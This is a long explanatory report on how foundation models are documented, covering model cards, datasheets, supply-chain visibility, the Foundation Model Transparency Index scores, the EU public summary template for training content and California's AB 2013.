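# Documenting foundation models: what should be recorded, and who should record it

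## Model documentation and the organisations in the supply chain

Model documentation is the written record of who built an AI model, what data they used, how they tested it, what uses they intended and where they know it fails. It can be a one-page summary on a download site, a technical report of fifty pages or more, or a file that only a regulator reads. Foundation models (which EU law calls general-purpose AI models) are trained on broad data and can be adapted by other people to many tasks. They are hard to document because one organisation trains the model, others alter it and others use it, so the facts about it are scattered among them.

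A buyer uses this record to choose a model, and needs more than test scores to do so. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation*, give the example of a music recommender whose developers measured how well it matched listeners' existing tastes. Those scores are of little use to a team that wants to help listeners discover new genres, but the team can only notice this if the developers described the test. A company that has already chosen a model uses the record to run it safely. It needs to know, for instance, whether the safeguards against harmful output still work after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data), which often weakens them.

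People wrongly refused a loan or a benefit by a system need the model's documentation to appeal and to find out who is responsible. *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues) counts this kind of recourse, alongside audit, among the main reasons to document. A regulator that supervises a model's maker also has to start from some account of what the maker did.

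Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 proposed documentation methods and 21 empirical studies, and found mixed evidence on whether documentation improves how organisations govern AI. They also distinguish documentation from transparency. A developer can keep excellent internal records without publishing them, or leave their contents out of a polished public report.

### Datasheets, model cards and FactSheets

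The main forms of documentation date from 2018 and 2019 and borrowed from older industries. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) took the idea from electronics, where every capacitor comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results, and proposed the same for the data that developers use to train and test models. The datasheet is a list of questions for the people who create a dataset, in seven groups that follow the work from motivation through collection and labelling to maintenance. The questions include who paid for the dataset, whether the people in it consented, and whether there are tasks for which nobody should use it. The datasheet was meant partly to make the creators think, so they were to answer by hand while the work was going on.

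Gebru and colleagues tested the questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. Teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the researchers spread those questions across the stages of the work.

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They proposed that whoever releases a model attach a one- or two-page model card with nine sections, including intended use, evaluation data, training data, and caveats. The core of the card is test results broken down by group, such as age, gender or skin type, and by combinations of groups. Their first example describes a classifier that detects smiles in photographs. It wrongly labelled older men as smiling far more often than it did other groups, which an overall accuracy figure would have hidden. The second describes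 a tool that scores online comments for toxicity. Its first version did badly on comments containing words like "gay" and "lesbian" and a later version did much better, so Mitchell and colleagues wanted an updated card with every release. They acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its writer's honesty.

In *FactSheets*, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM (2018) shifted the focus of documentation again, to the finished service. They pointed out that a customer who sends audio to a translation service and gets audio back never deals directly with a model. The service may use several models, and it can be unsafe even if each component is safe. They therefore asked the service's supplier for a declaration like those that telecommunications equipment makers already issue, covering purpose, performance, safety, security and lineage (the history of the data and models inside). The declaration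 would be voluntary at first. Michael Hind, one of the IBM researchers, later joined Chmielinski and colleagues in arguing that documentation should be mandatory whenever anyone creates, uses or sells a dataset, model or AI system.

### One team, one task

These forms differ, but they all suit a situation in which one team builds something for one job, tests it on that job and knows roughly where it will be used. The same person can then fill in both "intended use" and "test results", and the results will be relevant to that use. *Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the older setting similarly, with narrow tasks, predictable outputs, little modification after release and a single organisation in charge.

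Early work on documentation partly anticipated that several organisations would be involved. Gebru and colleagues acknowledged that creators of a dataset cannot anticipate every use. Arnold and colleagues expected some services to contain other firms' models, and proposed that each supplier collect FactSheets from its own suppliers, relying on market pressure to make them cooperate. The smile detector was itself built on a model trained to recognise faces. Its card mentions this in half a line, which may be enough for a smile detector, but does not say who did that training or on which faces.

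When a product is built on a foundation model, that earlier model makes up most of the product. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term and called such models "unfinished intermediate objects". It described five stages (data creation, data curation, training, adaptation and deployment) and noted that a different organisation could carry out each one. The developer at the training stage can't write an informative "intended use" section, because other people will decide the uses later. It also can't tabulate errors as it could for a smile detector, whose answers can be checked against the photographs, because there is no agreed answer key for a good legal summary or an unbiased reply.

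As a fallback, Bommasani and colleagues suggested that developers measure the model on a representative set of stand-in tasks and commit to documenting the results, much as makers of metals and plastics publish data sheets for materials that others will shape. This is sensible but limited, because customers then alter the model itself. Tang and colleagues cite an industry study in which some fine-tuned variants were 21 times more likely than their parent models to produce toxic content. Even if the parent model's card was accurate, it describes a model that the customer is no longer running. An adapted model can also inherit its parent's flaws, and the people who adapted it may never have looked for them.

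Responsibility for documentation also becomes less clear. Tang and colleagues interviewed 17 developers who document generative models on open platforms and found them unsure who should record bias, risks in particular settings, or unintended uses. Earlier studies had mostly found that practitioners knew what to write but lacked the time or support to write it.

### Who can see what

To see where the gaps are, suppose Company A trains a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 15 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words), some of them bought from a data supplier. It posts the trained parameters on a hosting platform for anyone to download. Company B downloads them, fine-tunes the model on clinical text to draft medical notes, and sells the result as a product. A hospital deploys the product on its wards.

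Firms commonly fine-tune models that another company developed. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes two firms that fine-tuned OpenAI's models on their own legal data. OpenAI supplied the models and the computing power, and the firms supplied documents and expertise.

| Actor | What it can observe | What it cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| **Data supplier**: collects, licenses or labels data | Where its data came from, on what terms, who labelled it | What else A trained on, and what the model learned from it all |
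| **Original developer** (A): trains the model from the start and first releases it | The full training data, the computing power used, its own test results | What B changed, where the product runs, most failures after download |
| **Hosting platform**: stores and distributes models | The files, the download counts, whatever description the uploader wrote | The training data, any ancestry the uploader left out, use after download |
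| **Modifier** (B): changes an existing model | Its own fine-tuning data, and its tests before and after the change | A's training data and unpublished tests |
| **Downstream provider** (B again): builds a system on the model | The product's instructions, filters and databases, and customers' complaints | Causes of failure that lie in A's training, and most of what happens on the ward |
| **Deployer** (the hospital): uses the system in its own work | Its patients, its staff, the errors that doctors catch | How A and B built and tested the model, and failures at other hospitals |
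| **Regulator**: supervises some or all of the others | Whatever the law lets it demand, from many firms at once | Anything that nobody recorded |

Writers use these labels differently. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for a company like B, while the EU's AI Act uses it for the hospital. One company can also hold several roles, as B does here. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research laboratory, supplies models and operates a chatbot. The paper starts from 36 model developers and uses more than 13,000 public documents to trace relationships among about 9,700 organisations, though its map leaves out private deals. Because one company can hold several roles, it makes more sense to attach a duty to document to a role than to a type of company, and the law does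 divide its duties by role.

Hosting platforms mostly have only the information that uploaders choose to write, though they seem the natural place to keep records because so many models pass through them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found cards for 67% of models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, with a median length of about 238 words. The documentation is weakest on ancestry. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) covered some 800,000 models on the same site and found that about 60% had no card, or a card with nothing useful about the model they came from. From a manual check of 500 cards, it estimated that fewer than half of the remaining models named their immediate parent rather than the original ancestor, which leaves perhaps one model in five with a traceable parent.

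This is more than a minor nuisance because not everyone takes models straight from the original developer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads on Hugging Face are of models at least two rounds of modification away from the original. If B had started from a stranger's compressed copy of A's model, B's model card might well name A but not the stranger.

Further down the chain, organisations can be unable to see all of a product's plain-text instructions. Companies steer a model with a system prompt, a standing text that the model receives before each user's message. Several organisations can each add one, and *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each sees only its own. Suppose B's prompt asks for brevity and the hospital's adds a rule about which findings to put first. If the notes then start to serve one group of patients worse, neither B nor the hospital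 can see both prompts.

If A never released the parameters and B did its fine-tuning on A's servers, A could see more of B's work, as far as their contract allowed, but B would see less of the model. Some information would still be missing, though more of it would be missing on B's side. Open release also has limits. Neumann and Singh (2026) observe in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that anyone can inspect the downloaded model, but the filters, databases and interfaces that a company has built around it stay hidden.

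Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the organisation at the end of the supply chain may not know about a risk, and each needs a different remedy. First, a supplier may know about the risk but not disclose it, usually to protect commercial secrets. A disclosure rule can address this. Second, the supplier may not know that it created the risk, so it has nothing to disclose until somebody runs a test. Third, the risk may come from the combination of parts and appear only in use, which makes it the hardest kind to deal with.

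Neumann and Singh give an example of the last kind. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed" into a company's support chatbot. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a bought-in classifier labels the case a mental health crisis, a language model writes a therapeutic reply, and the company receives a formal report about a moment of ordinary stress. Each supplier could have documented its own component accurately without anyone foreseeing this. The company running the chatbot is the first that could notice the problem, so some of the documentation has to go from the company back to its suppliers.

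The table omits the person with the least information. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) puts users and consumers at the end of the supply chain and describes large differences in what each party knows. For example, a hospital patient may never learn that software drafted the note.

Suppose the note omits an allergy and the patient is harmed. The cause might be a gap in A's training data, a side effect of B's fine-tuning that B never tested for, or a hospital template that cuts long notes short. An investigator would need facts from all three organisations, but could get only those that someone had already recorded. Which facts must be recorded, and which organisation must record each of them?

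## How to decide which characteristics belong on the list

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the broadest inventory of facts a developer could disclose about a foundation model. Researchers at Stanford and other American universities have used it since 2023 to score large AI companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version, which has 100 indicators in three groups.

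| Group | Topics | Examples of what a company should disclose | Average points in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Resources** (34 items) | Training data, computing power, energy, methods, cost | The five largest sources of licensed data; the pay and location of data workers; the water used in the final training run | 9.2 |
| **The model** (30 items) | Basic properties, access, capabilities, risks, safeguards, release | Any models it derives from; how far test questions overlap with the training data; the level of risk the company considers unacceptable | 13.8 |
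| **Use** (36 items) | Amount and kind of use, impact, monitoring, rules for users, accountability | Monthly users of the company's main products; how often it enforces its rules; its largest government contracts | 17.8 |

A few items concern the company more than the model, such as its organisation chart and its protection for whistleblowers.

### How the scoring works

Each indicator has a name, a one-line question, notes on what counts as an answer and a sample answer. A company gets one point or none for each indicator, so the wording matters. In the first two editions, a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation". Now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for after the initial training on broad data. Where a full answer would take pages, as with data sources, the researchers ask only for the five largest.

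A company can earn some points by admitting that it doesn't have the information or can't share it. A company that trains on rented machines, for example, may not know how much electricity they used, and it gets the point if it says so and names the firm that does know. That seems right, since the reader learns whom to ask. A company also generally gets the point if it makes clear that a contract forbids disclosure, which is harder to defend. A company can therefore score 70 without disclosing 70 facts.

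For the 2025 edition, seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on six more from public documents. Two researchers separately scored each company on each of 100 indicators. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and discussed the rest. The companies then saw their scores and could add or correct information, which raised the average by almost ten points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. So a score partly reflects how much work a company was willing to put into the exercise, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge.

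### What the scores show

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in any edition. Writer, which sells models to businesses, came second with 72, followed by AI21 Labs with 66 and Anthropic with 46. xAI and the image company Midjourney had the lowest scores, at 14 each.

Companies disclosed least about what went into their models and about the models' use and impact after release. On average they earned 15% of the points for properties of the training data (such as its size or languages), 26% for computing power, 25% for usage and 29% for impact. They did far better on release practices and rules for users, at 69% each. Twelve of the 13 published test results for their model's capabilities, but none disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers can't tell how much of a good result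 comes from memorization.

Firms that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points. The seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that mainly serve consumers, Meta and Midjourney, averaged about 23. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask more questions than consumers do because they take on a model's risks when they build on it. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited because there are only four business-facing firms, and one of them, Amazon, scored 39, much like the companies outside the group.

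Most of the gap between open and closed developers comes from IBM. Companies whose main model anyone can download averaged 50, against 35 for the others, but without IBM the open group averaged 39. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, probably the best-known open developers in the index, averaged 30. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) similarly reports that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the account of the training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. People can inspect and run a model they download, but the file doesn't include a record of how the model was made.

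### Did transparency decline?

The researchers' own announcement, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), refers in its title to the fall from 58 to about 40, though it also mentions that the criteria had changed. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged.

The companies changed too. Five firms that had averaged a little over 60 in 2024 dropped out, and four newcomers averaged about 22. Companies were also less willing to take part. According to the index's results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies that the researchers contacted in 2024 agreed to write a report, and 30% did in 2025. This matters because self-written reports scored about twice as high as the ones the researchers compiled. A company can put unpublished facts in its own report, and the researchers can't.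 (Companies that decline to write one may also be more secretive to begin with. On six items that depend on something already public, they still scored lower, though by much less.)

Comparing the same companies across both editions removes some of these effects. The average score of the nine companies in both fell from about 55 to 49, a drop of six points rather than the headline 17. Two of the nine, Anthropic and Mistral, wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Without them, the average fell from 56 to 54. Because the 2025 questions were stricter, that difference may not be a real decline.

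Although the average stayed flat, individual scores moved a lot in both directions. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta fell from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35. Some companies also withdrew facts they had previously disclosed, which no change in scoring can explain. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, and OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4. Several important developers did become more secretive, but the 17-point drop is a poor measure of how much the industry changed.

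The earlier rise from 37 to 58 also needs careful interpretation. In 2024 companies wrote their own reports for the first time, and much of the gain came from facts in those reports, though those facts did at least become public.

As of early December 2026 there was no newer edition. The 2025 scores cover models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which their makers have since replaced. The researchers finished scoring before EU penalties for model developers took effect in August 2026.

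### What the index leaves undecided

A list of what companies could disclose doesn't determine what they should disclose. The sharpest criticism on this point came from EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models. Responding to the 2023 edition of the index, EleutherAI argued that it measures how well a company has documented a commercial product, and that transparency matters only as a means to other goals, such as holding a developer to account.

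EleutherAI's critique used BLOOM-Z as its main example, an openly released research model that the critics or their institutions had helped to create. BLOOM-Z lost points because the project had not stated its policies on storing and selling user data, even though it collected none. The critics judged that more than ten questions made no sense for a research model. Releasing the model's parameters and training data, which researchers would consider the most important part of transparency, earned only three points out of 100. EleutherAI predicted that large firms would hire people to write something under every heading, whether or not it was useful. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

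The 2025 edition meets part of this criticism. It has stricter definitions and covers only companies. But releasing a model's parameters still earns one point, the same as publishing terms of use, which all 13 companies did. Wan and colleagues also remark that nearly all of IBM's answers copied the format of the sample answers. That could be harmless standardisation or it could be coaching to the test, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. (Stanford's AI institute has partnerships with IBM and Google. The researchers disclose this and state that it did not affect the scores.)

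Asking people what they consider important doesn't help much either. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build with it and 56 policymakers about 13 kinds of transparency. Every group rated every kind at about 4 out of 5 or higher. Differences appeared when people had to choose only three for a particular situation. For a low-stakes question about a chatbot's answer, 56% of the builders picked at least one item on governance, such as audits or information about training data, and 15% picked limits on use. For a choice between models, those shares rose to 77% and 38%. The situations were imagined, but the results suggest that a list should start from a decision somebody has to make.

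### Five tests for an item

The most important test is whether an item would change what some reader does. A hospital choosing a model to draft medical notes might well reject one whose training data contained hardly any clinical text, but the developer's organisation chart is unlikely to affect its decision.

The item also has to be measurable, meaning that two honest people would arrive at roughly the same answer. The cost of building a model can fail this test. IBM reported a cost of about $10 million for one of its models, including $4 million for processing data. The company Writer reported $7–8 million for its own model but listed no data costs, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

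Someone other than the documentation's writer should also be able to check what it says about each characteristic. Only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat their capability tests. The public has to take the company's word for many facts about a closed model, but an auditor or regulator with access to the files could still check them.

An item is worth requiring from a developer only if the developer knows it and the reader cannot easily find it out. Prices fail this test because anyone can look them up. What happens inside a customer's business also fails, because the developer usually doesn't know about it.

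Finally, the benefit of including an item should outweigh the staff time needed to write it and keep it current, and any loss of trade secrets or security. Google, for example, refuses to publish computing power and parameter counts because rivals or attackers could combine them with other details to reconstruct its approach. If that is right, one can't judge the risk of each item separately, because each becomes more revealing as others are published.

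An item that fails a test doesn't always have to be removed. If it would change nobody's decision, it should come off the list. If people would measure it differently, its definition needs revising. An item that the public can't check may belong in a regulator's file, and one that the developer doesn't know may belong on another company's list. If the burden comes from publishing an item, the developer can still record it and show it to fewer people.

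### The CLeAR principles

In addition to these tests for single items, Chmielinski and colleagues offer four principles, called CLeAR, for the document as a whole. Documentation should be comparable, with a set format that lets readers compare two models. It should be legible, so that its intended readers can understand it, and actionable, with the right amount of detail for a decision. It should also be robust, by which they mean that someone keeps it up to date.

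Chmielinski and colleagues acknowledge that the principles conflict with each other. A fixed format leaves out details that matter for one kind of system. For software that looks for cancer in scans, the most important figure is how many real cancers it finds, because a missed one can be fatal. For a spam filter, overall accuracy may be enough, since losing a real email can be as bad as letting spam through. A document that covers everything becomes too long to act on, and keeping it current takes staff away from other work. They propose a small base set for everything (intended use for all systems, plus source and licence for datasets), with further items added depending on the setting. They also recommend separate versions for different readers, or a single layered document that starts with a summary.

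Comparability is the principle developers have least reason to satisfy on their own, because a company looks better when it picks its own format. Outsiders sometimes make the documentation comparable instead. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns the laboratories' documents into trading cards, so that readers can compare models and see gaps in the reporting.

Legibility is also a problem. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, 76% of builders knew of model cards, compared with 32% of ordinary users, and the users who knew of documentation tools found them less useful than builders did. A model card can still be a good document, but publishing one is not enough to inform the public.

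CLeAR does not specify which items to include beyond the base set. Two developers could follow all four of its principles and still produce quite different lists, so the principles work best when used with the tests.

### Parameter count, languages and users

The parameter count, the number people quote most often, is most useful to customers who already have it. Company B, which downloads Company A's model to build its medical product, needs the count to work out how much memory to rent, but can read it from the downloaded file. If A kept the model on its own servers, only A could supply the count, but B would have little use for it because B would care about price, speed and quality instead.

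A regulator, by contrast, can use the parameter count to help estimate how much computing power went into training. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the record should give both the total and the active number. Publishing these numbers has no drawback for open models. In the 2025 index, six companies disclosed none of the basic information about their model, and all six keep their parameters private. For closed models, the tests favour a confidential record over a public one, and Google's objection has much less force against a confidential record.

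There is a stronger case for publishing the language mix of the training data. A hospital in Lisbon would want to know whether a model had seen much Portuguese before paying for a trial. Results from a good test in Portuguese would tell it more, but many languages and specialised tasks have no good test, and in those cases the mix is a useful warning. Only the developer knows the mix, and reporting it should take little extra work because developers often sort text by language while cleaning it.

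Developers need a rule for measuring the mix of languages in training data, because a language's share can depend on whether they count documents or tokens, and whether they count before or after filtering. Checking the reported share is harder. An outsider can notice that a model writes poor Portuguese, but can't verify that 3% of its data was Portuguese without seeing the data. Publishing a rounded percentage seems unlikely to help attackers plant harmful material in training data, the risk Google cites to justify some of its secrecy about that data. Even so, only IBM and possibly Writer, among the 13 companies, disclosed the mix.

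The number of users rarely, if ever, affects a purchase, but it could affect what a regulator does. A fault in a model that reaches 50 million people deserves attention sooner than the same fault in one that reaches 5,000. But the original developer often can't supply the number. Company A knows how many people use its own chatbot but not how many patients B's product affects. IBM and Writer both disclosed that they lack information from their customers about how much those customers use their models and what they use them for. Counting the users of a model that anyone can download would mean monitoring them, which EleutherAI called a breach of trust.

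A count of users can leave out the people a fault would hurt. The doctor who opens B's product is a user, but the patient whose note it drafts may never touch it. Each company that runs a service could report its own users and, where possible, the people affected. Someone with access to all the reports, most likely a regulator, would then have to add up the numbers and account for double counting.

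### A long list for everyone or a short one that varies

The best argument for a long uniform list is that nobody knows beforehand which fact will matter. The allergy missing from the hospital's note had three possible causes. A short list written for buyers could easily miss two of them, and once a patient has been harmed it may be too late to recover the facts. A fixed list also shows what companies leave out. IBM earned all 34 points for resources while Mistral and Midjourney earned none, so a company that calls such disclosure impossible would have to explain how IBM managed it. If every sector or type of model has its own list, companies can also lobby to remove awkward items one by one.

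IBM has shown that a business can disclose these things, but it gains from being open because it advertises its models to business customers as trustworthy. A company whose main advantage is a secret training method would lose more by disclosing the same things.

Those who prefer a short list argue that small developers can't spare people to report on 100 items. One company turned down the 2025 index because its team was too busy. A longer report about the model also would not give ordinary users what they most wanted in a survey by Smith and colleagues, which was sources for an answer and some sign of how certain the system was. Only 28% of these users thought that current practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders. Smith and colleagues conclude that no single standard can serve everyone.

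*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, has a shorter list designed for that audience. Its 21 questions are based on the documentation criteria of the EU's AI Act, and each is worth up to two points. The 39 models in it averaged 64%. Apertus 70B, a Swiss model designed with the Act in mind, scored highest at 90.5%. OpenAI's two downloadable models scored 74%, although OpenAI scored only 35 out of 100 in the transparency index with o3. The two scores don't conflict, because they cover different models and different questions, but readers need to know which list a transparency score refers to.

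Supporters of a long list can answer that reading is getting easier. Wan and colleagues used an AI agent to search for companies' disclosures alongside their own team. On average, the agent found information the team had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information the team had found on eight. People still had to throw out results that only looked relevant. With such tools, a hospital could search a 200-page record for answers to the three questions it cares about. But faster search doesn't make vague answers clearer, and somebody still has to write the answers.

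Much of the disagreement goes away if recording and publishing are separate duties. A developer can keep a long record during the work, when most facts are easy to note down, and give each reader a short extract. Chmielinski and colleagues also warn that documentation written afterwards tends to be less accurate. The EU's Model Documentation Form already separates the two duties in part by marking which reader may see each item.

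The published part could then be a small core that is the same for every model, with additions where the risk is higher or the reader has a particular need. Companies should have to give a reason for leaving a core item blank. "Does not apply", "we don't know, ask our cloud supplier" and "we know and won't publish it" are different answers, and a reader can act on each. Under such a rule, BLOOM-Z would also not have lost points for data that was never collected.

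## Documenting training data, computing power and energy

Company A could have gathered its 15 trillion tokens in several ways. It could have downloaded existing collections, such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. It could also have run its own crawler (a program that copies pages from many sites), bought archives from publishers, hired people to write examples, reused its customers' chats, or generated text with another model. Developers of large models usually combine several of these methods, and each raises different questions about rights and quality.

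### What a developer can record about its data

For every source, A can record the name, the version, the dates of collection and how it got the data. The version matters because Common Crawl, for example, releases new snapshots periodically. If A names only the archive, a newspaper can't look up which of its articles were in the snapshot A used.

Documentation should record a dataset's licence separately from the licences of the works inside it, because the first may not cover the second. For example, a dataset of photographs may be free to download even though the photographers may still own every picture. According to the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), the developers of the Swiss model Apertus dealt with this by using only the parts of a large legal dataset whose own licences allowed it.

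Personal data in a training set is hard to measure. Software can find e-mail addresses and phone numbers in web text, but it will miss many passages that identify somebody, such as a forum post about a named neighbour's illness. A single count of personal data items would therefore look more exact than it is. A more useful record would list the sources likely to contain personal data, the filter the developer ran, and how many known examples the filter caught in a test.

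If the training data includes synthetic data (text or images generated by a model), the developer should name the model that generated it and state what share of the training data it makes up, because a model trained on another model's output can pick up that model's errors.

Documentation should cover filtering in more detail than it usually does. If a developer screened its text with a tool similar to the first toxicity scorer that Mitchell and colleagues described, it would remove a lot of harmless writing by and about gay people, and nobody could tell this from a list of sources. A record of how much each filter removed from each source would at least show outsiders where to check for such losses.

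Even the size of a dataset needs a definition. Developers count text in tokens, and different programs split the same text into different numbers of tokens, which is why the Swiss institute names its program beside its figure of 17 trillion. Removing duplicates also changes the count. Subject mix has the same problems as language mix, and someone must also decide what belongs to each subject, such as whether a forum post about migraine counts as medical text. A subject's percentage is therefore of little use without the rule used to sort the texts.

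People also write, label and check training data, often for contractors the developer hires. A could record where they work, what they earn per hour (counting time spent on rejected, unpaid tasks), and what support they get if they have to read violent or sexual material. The contractor has most of this information, so A would have to ask for it in the contract. Wan and colleagues score companies on data workers' wages, but neither the EU nor California requires developers to publish those wages.

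### The EU template, field by field

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is free and open-source. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the required form.

| Field | What the provider publishes | What it can leave out |
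|---|---|---|
| **1.1–1.2 Provider and model** | Contact details, model versions, release date, any parent model | The parent's training data, if the parent was already on the EU market |
| **1.3 Size and content** | A size band each for text, images, audio and video; types of content; languages; date of the newest data | Exact size and the mix of sources |
| **2.1 Public datasets** | A name and link for each "large" dataset | Names of smaller datasets |
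| **2.2.1 Licensed data** | Whether it has licensing deals, and for which media | Who the licensors are |
| **2.2.2 Other private data** | Names, if the public already knows them; otherwise a general description | All other names |
| **2.3 Crawled data** | Names, purposes and behaviour of crawlers; dates; kinds of site; a list of the top domains | Smaller sites, and individual pages and works |
| **2.4 User data** | Whether it trained on chats with the model or data from its other services, and which services | How much it used |
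| **2.5 Synthetic data** | Names of the generating models on the market; information about any others | How much it used |
| **2.6 Other sources** | A description, for example of scanned books or commissioned labelling | Pay and working conditions |
| **3.1 Opt-outs** | How it respects owners who have refused to let AI developers use their work | |
| **3.2 Illegal content** | A general description of how it removes such material | Details of its methods |

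The size bands are broad. The three bands for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion, so a model trained on 2 billion tokens and one trained on 9 trillion fall in the same band. The Commission chose broad bands to protect trade secrets.

A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type that the provider used. If 10 trillion of A's tokens came from public datasets, A would have to name only those with more than 300 billion tokens. A could describe a collection of 50 billion tokens of clinical text in general terms without naming it, even though that collection is probably the one that matters most to Company B and its hospital customers.

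For crawled data, the provider ranks web domains by how much content it took from each and lists the top 10%. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. If A crawled two million domains, it would list 200,000, and a small firm with the same crawl would list 1,000. Large sites tend to dominate a crawl, so A's list would probably cover most of the text. It would still leave out a photographer's personal site with forty pictures. The Commission recommends but does not require that providers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a site that isn't on the list.

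The domain rule also has a large gap, because it applies only to crawling that the provider did itself or commissioned. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset under field 2.1, so a developer that takes its web text from there has to name the archive but not the sites in it.

The treatment of licensed data has a similar weakness. The Commission justifies it by noting that the rights holders concerned already know about their own contracts. But a hospital or a researcher doesn't know about those contracts, and the Commission also intends the summary to help downstream companies and researchers.

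The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers have until August 2027 for older ones. Providers that keep training a model on new data must update its summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers, has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly but won't check whether a particular book or song was in the data.

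### What companies have published

For the first few months the largest companies published almost nothing. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025), Open Future complained that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all released new models in the EU without a meaningful summary. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (January 2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported that they had searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They did find four from smaller organisations, and a Microsoft document that resembled one.

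They graded these five on 242 criteria, such as whether the provider's name and contact details were there and whether a description was clear. One researcher scored each document and a second reviewed the scores, so the two did not grade independently. The Apertus document did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model got 33% and 25%. Microsoft's answer to the question about public data was that it follows the relevant laws on personal information.

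A provider can get a good grade without disclosing much, because the grade measures how well it filled in the form. Bria AI, which makes image models, scored 95% for usefulness partly because it trained only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data.

Many more summaries appeared around the time enforcement began, apparently because of the threat of fines, but they don't seem to contain much detail. The AI Accountability Lab, Blankvoort and Pandit's research group, keeps a running list called *GPAI Training Transparency*, which had 80 summaries by early December 2026. The lab had graded 64 of them, and only 15 earned an A or B for transparency. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and xAI got a C or C+. For usefulness, 27 of the 64 got a D or worse.

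The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it found none. Four are from IBM and two are from Writer, the two companies with the highest scores in the 2025 transparency index. The lab calls this part of its analysis preliminary and says that summaries are hard to find, so some of those it didn't find may exist.

A grade of C doesn't mean that a company broke the law, because Blankvoort and colleagues chose the weights themselves and counted optional fields as if they were compulsory. Regardless of the grading, providers that crawl the web must list domains, and the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no provider had named the specific sites it crawled.

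In the field for domain names, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) instead lists kinds of site, beginning with "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories". The only public dataset it names is Common Crawl, and it doesn't specify a snapshot. OpenAI added a third box, "Other", to the template's yes-or-no question on licensing deals, and ticked it. It answers "no" to training on users' interactions with the model but "yes" to training on data from its other services, and gives ChatGPT and Codex as examples. The "no" may be literally correct, since the public hadn't used GPT-6 Astra yet, but a reader who stopped there would be misled. The summary does name three OpenAI models that generated synthetic data.

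The Swiss institute's summary for Apertus 1.5 is much more informative. It links to the main datasets, gives their licences and points to a complete list. Because the datasets are public, a rights holder can search them for a particular work, which a summary alone would not allow. But the institute ticked "yes" for crawlers and for synthetic data without giving the follow-up details. The lab gave the summary a B+ for transparency. Apertus shows that a detailed summary is possible, but not that it would be easy for every developer, because a publicly minded project that avoids restrictive licences has less to lose from openness than OpenAI does.

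### California's AB 2013

California's disclosure law, AB 2013, passed in September 2024 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use, and it covers releases from 2022 onward. It has no exemption for small companies and no general exemption for open models.

*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the twelve topics that a developer must address on its website. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the purpose and type of the data, the number of data points, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. The developer must also state whether the data contains copyrighted material, personal information or aggregate information about consumers. The remaining topics are data cleaning, the dates of collection and first use, and synthetic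 data.

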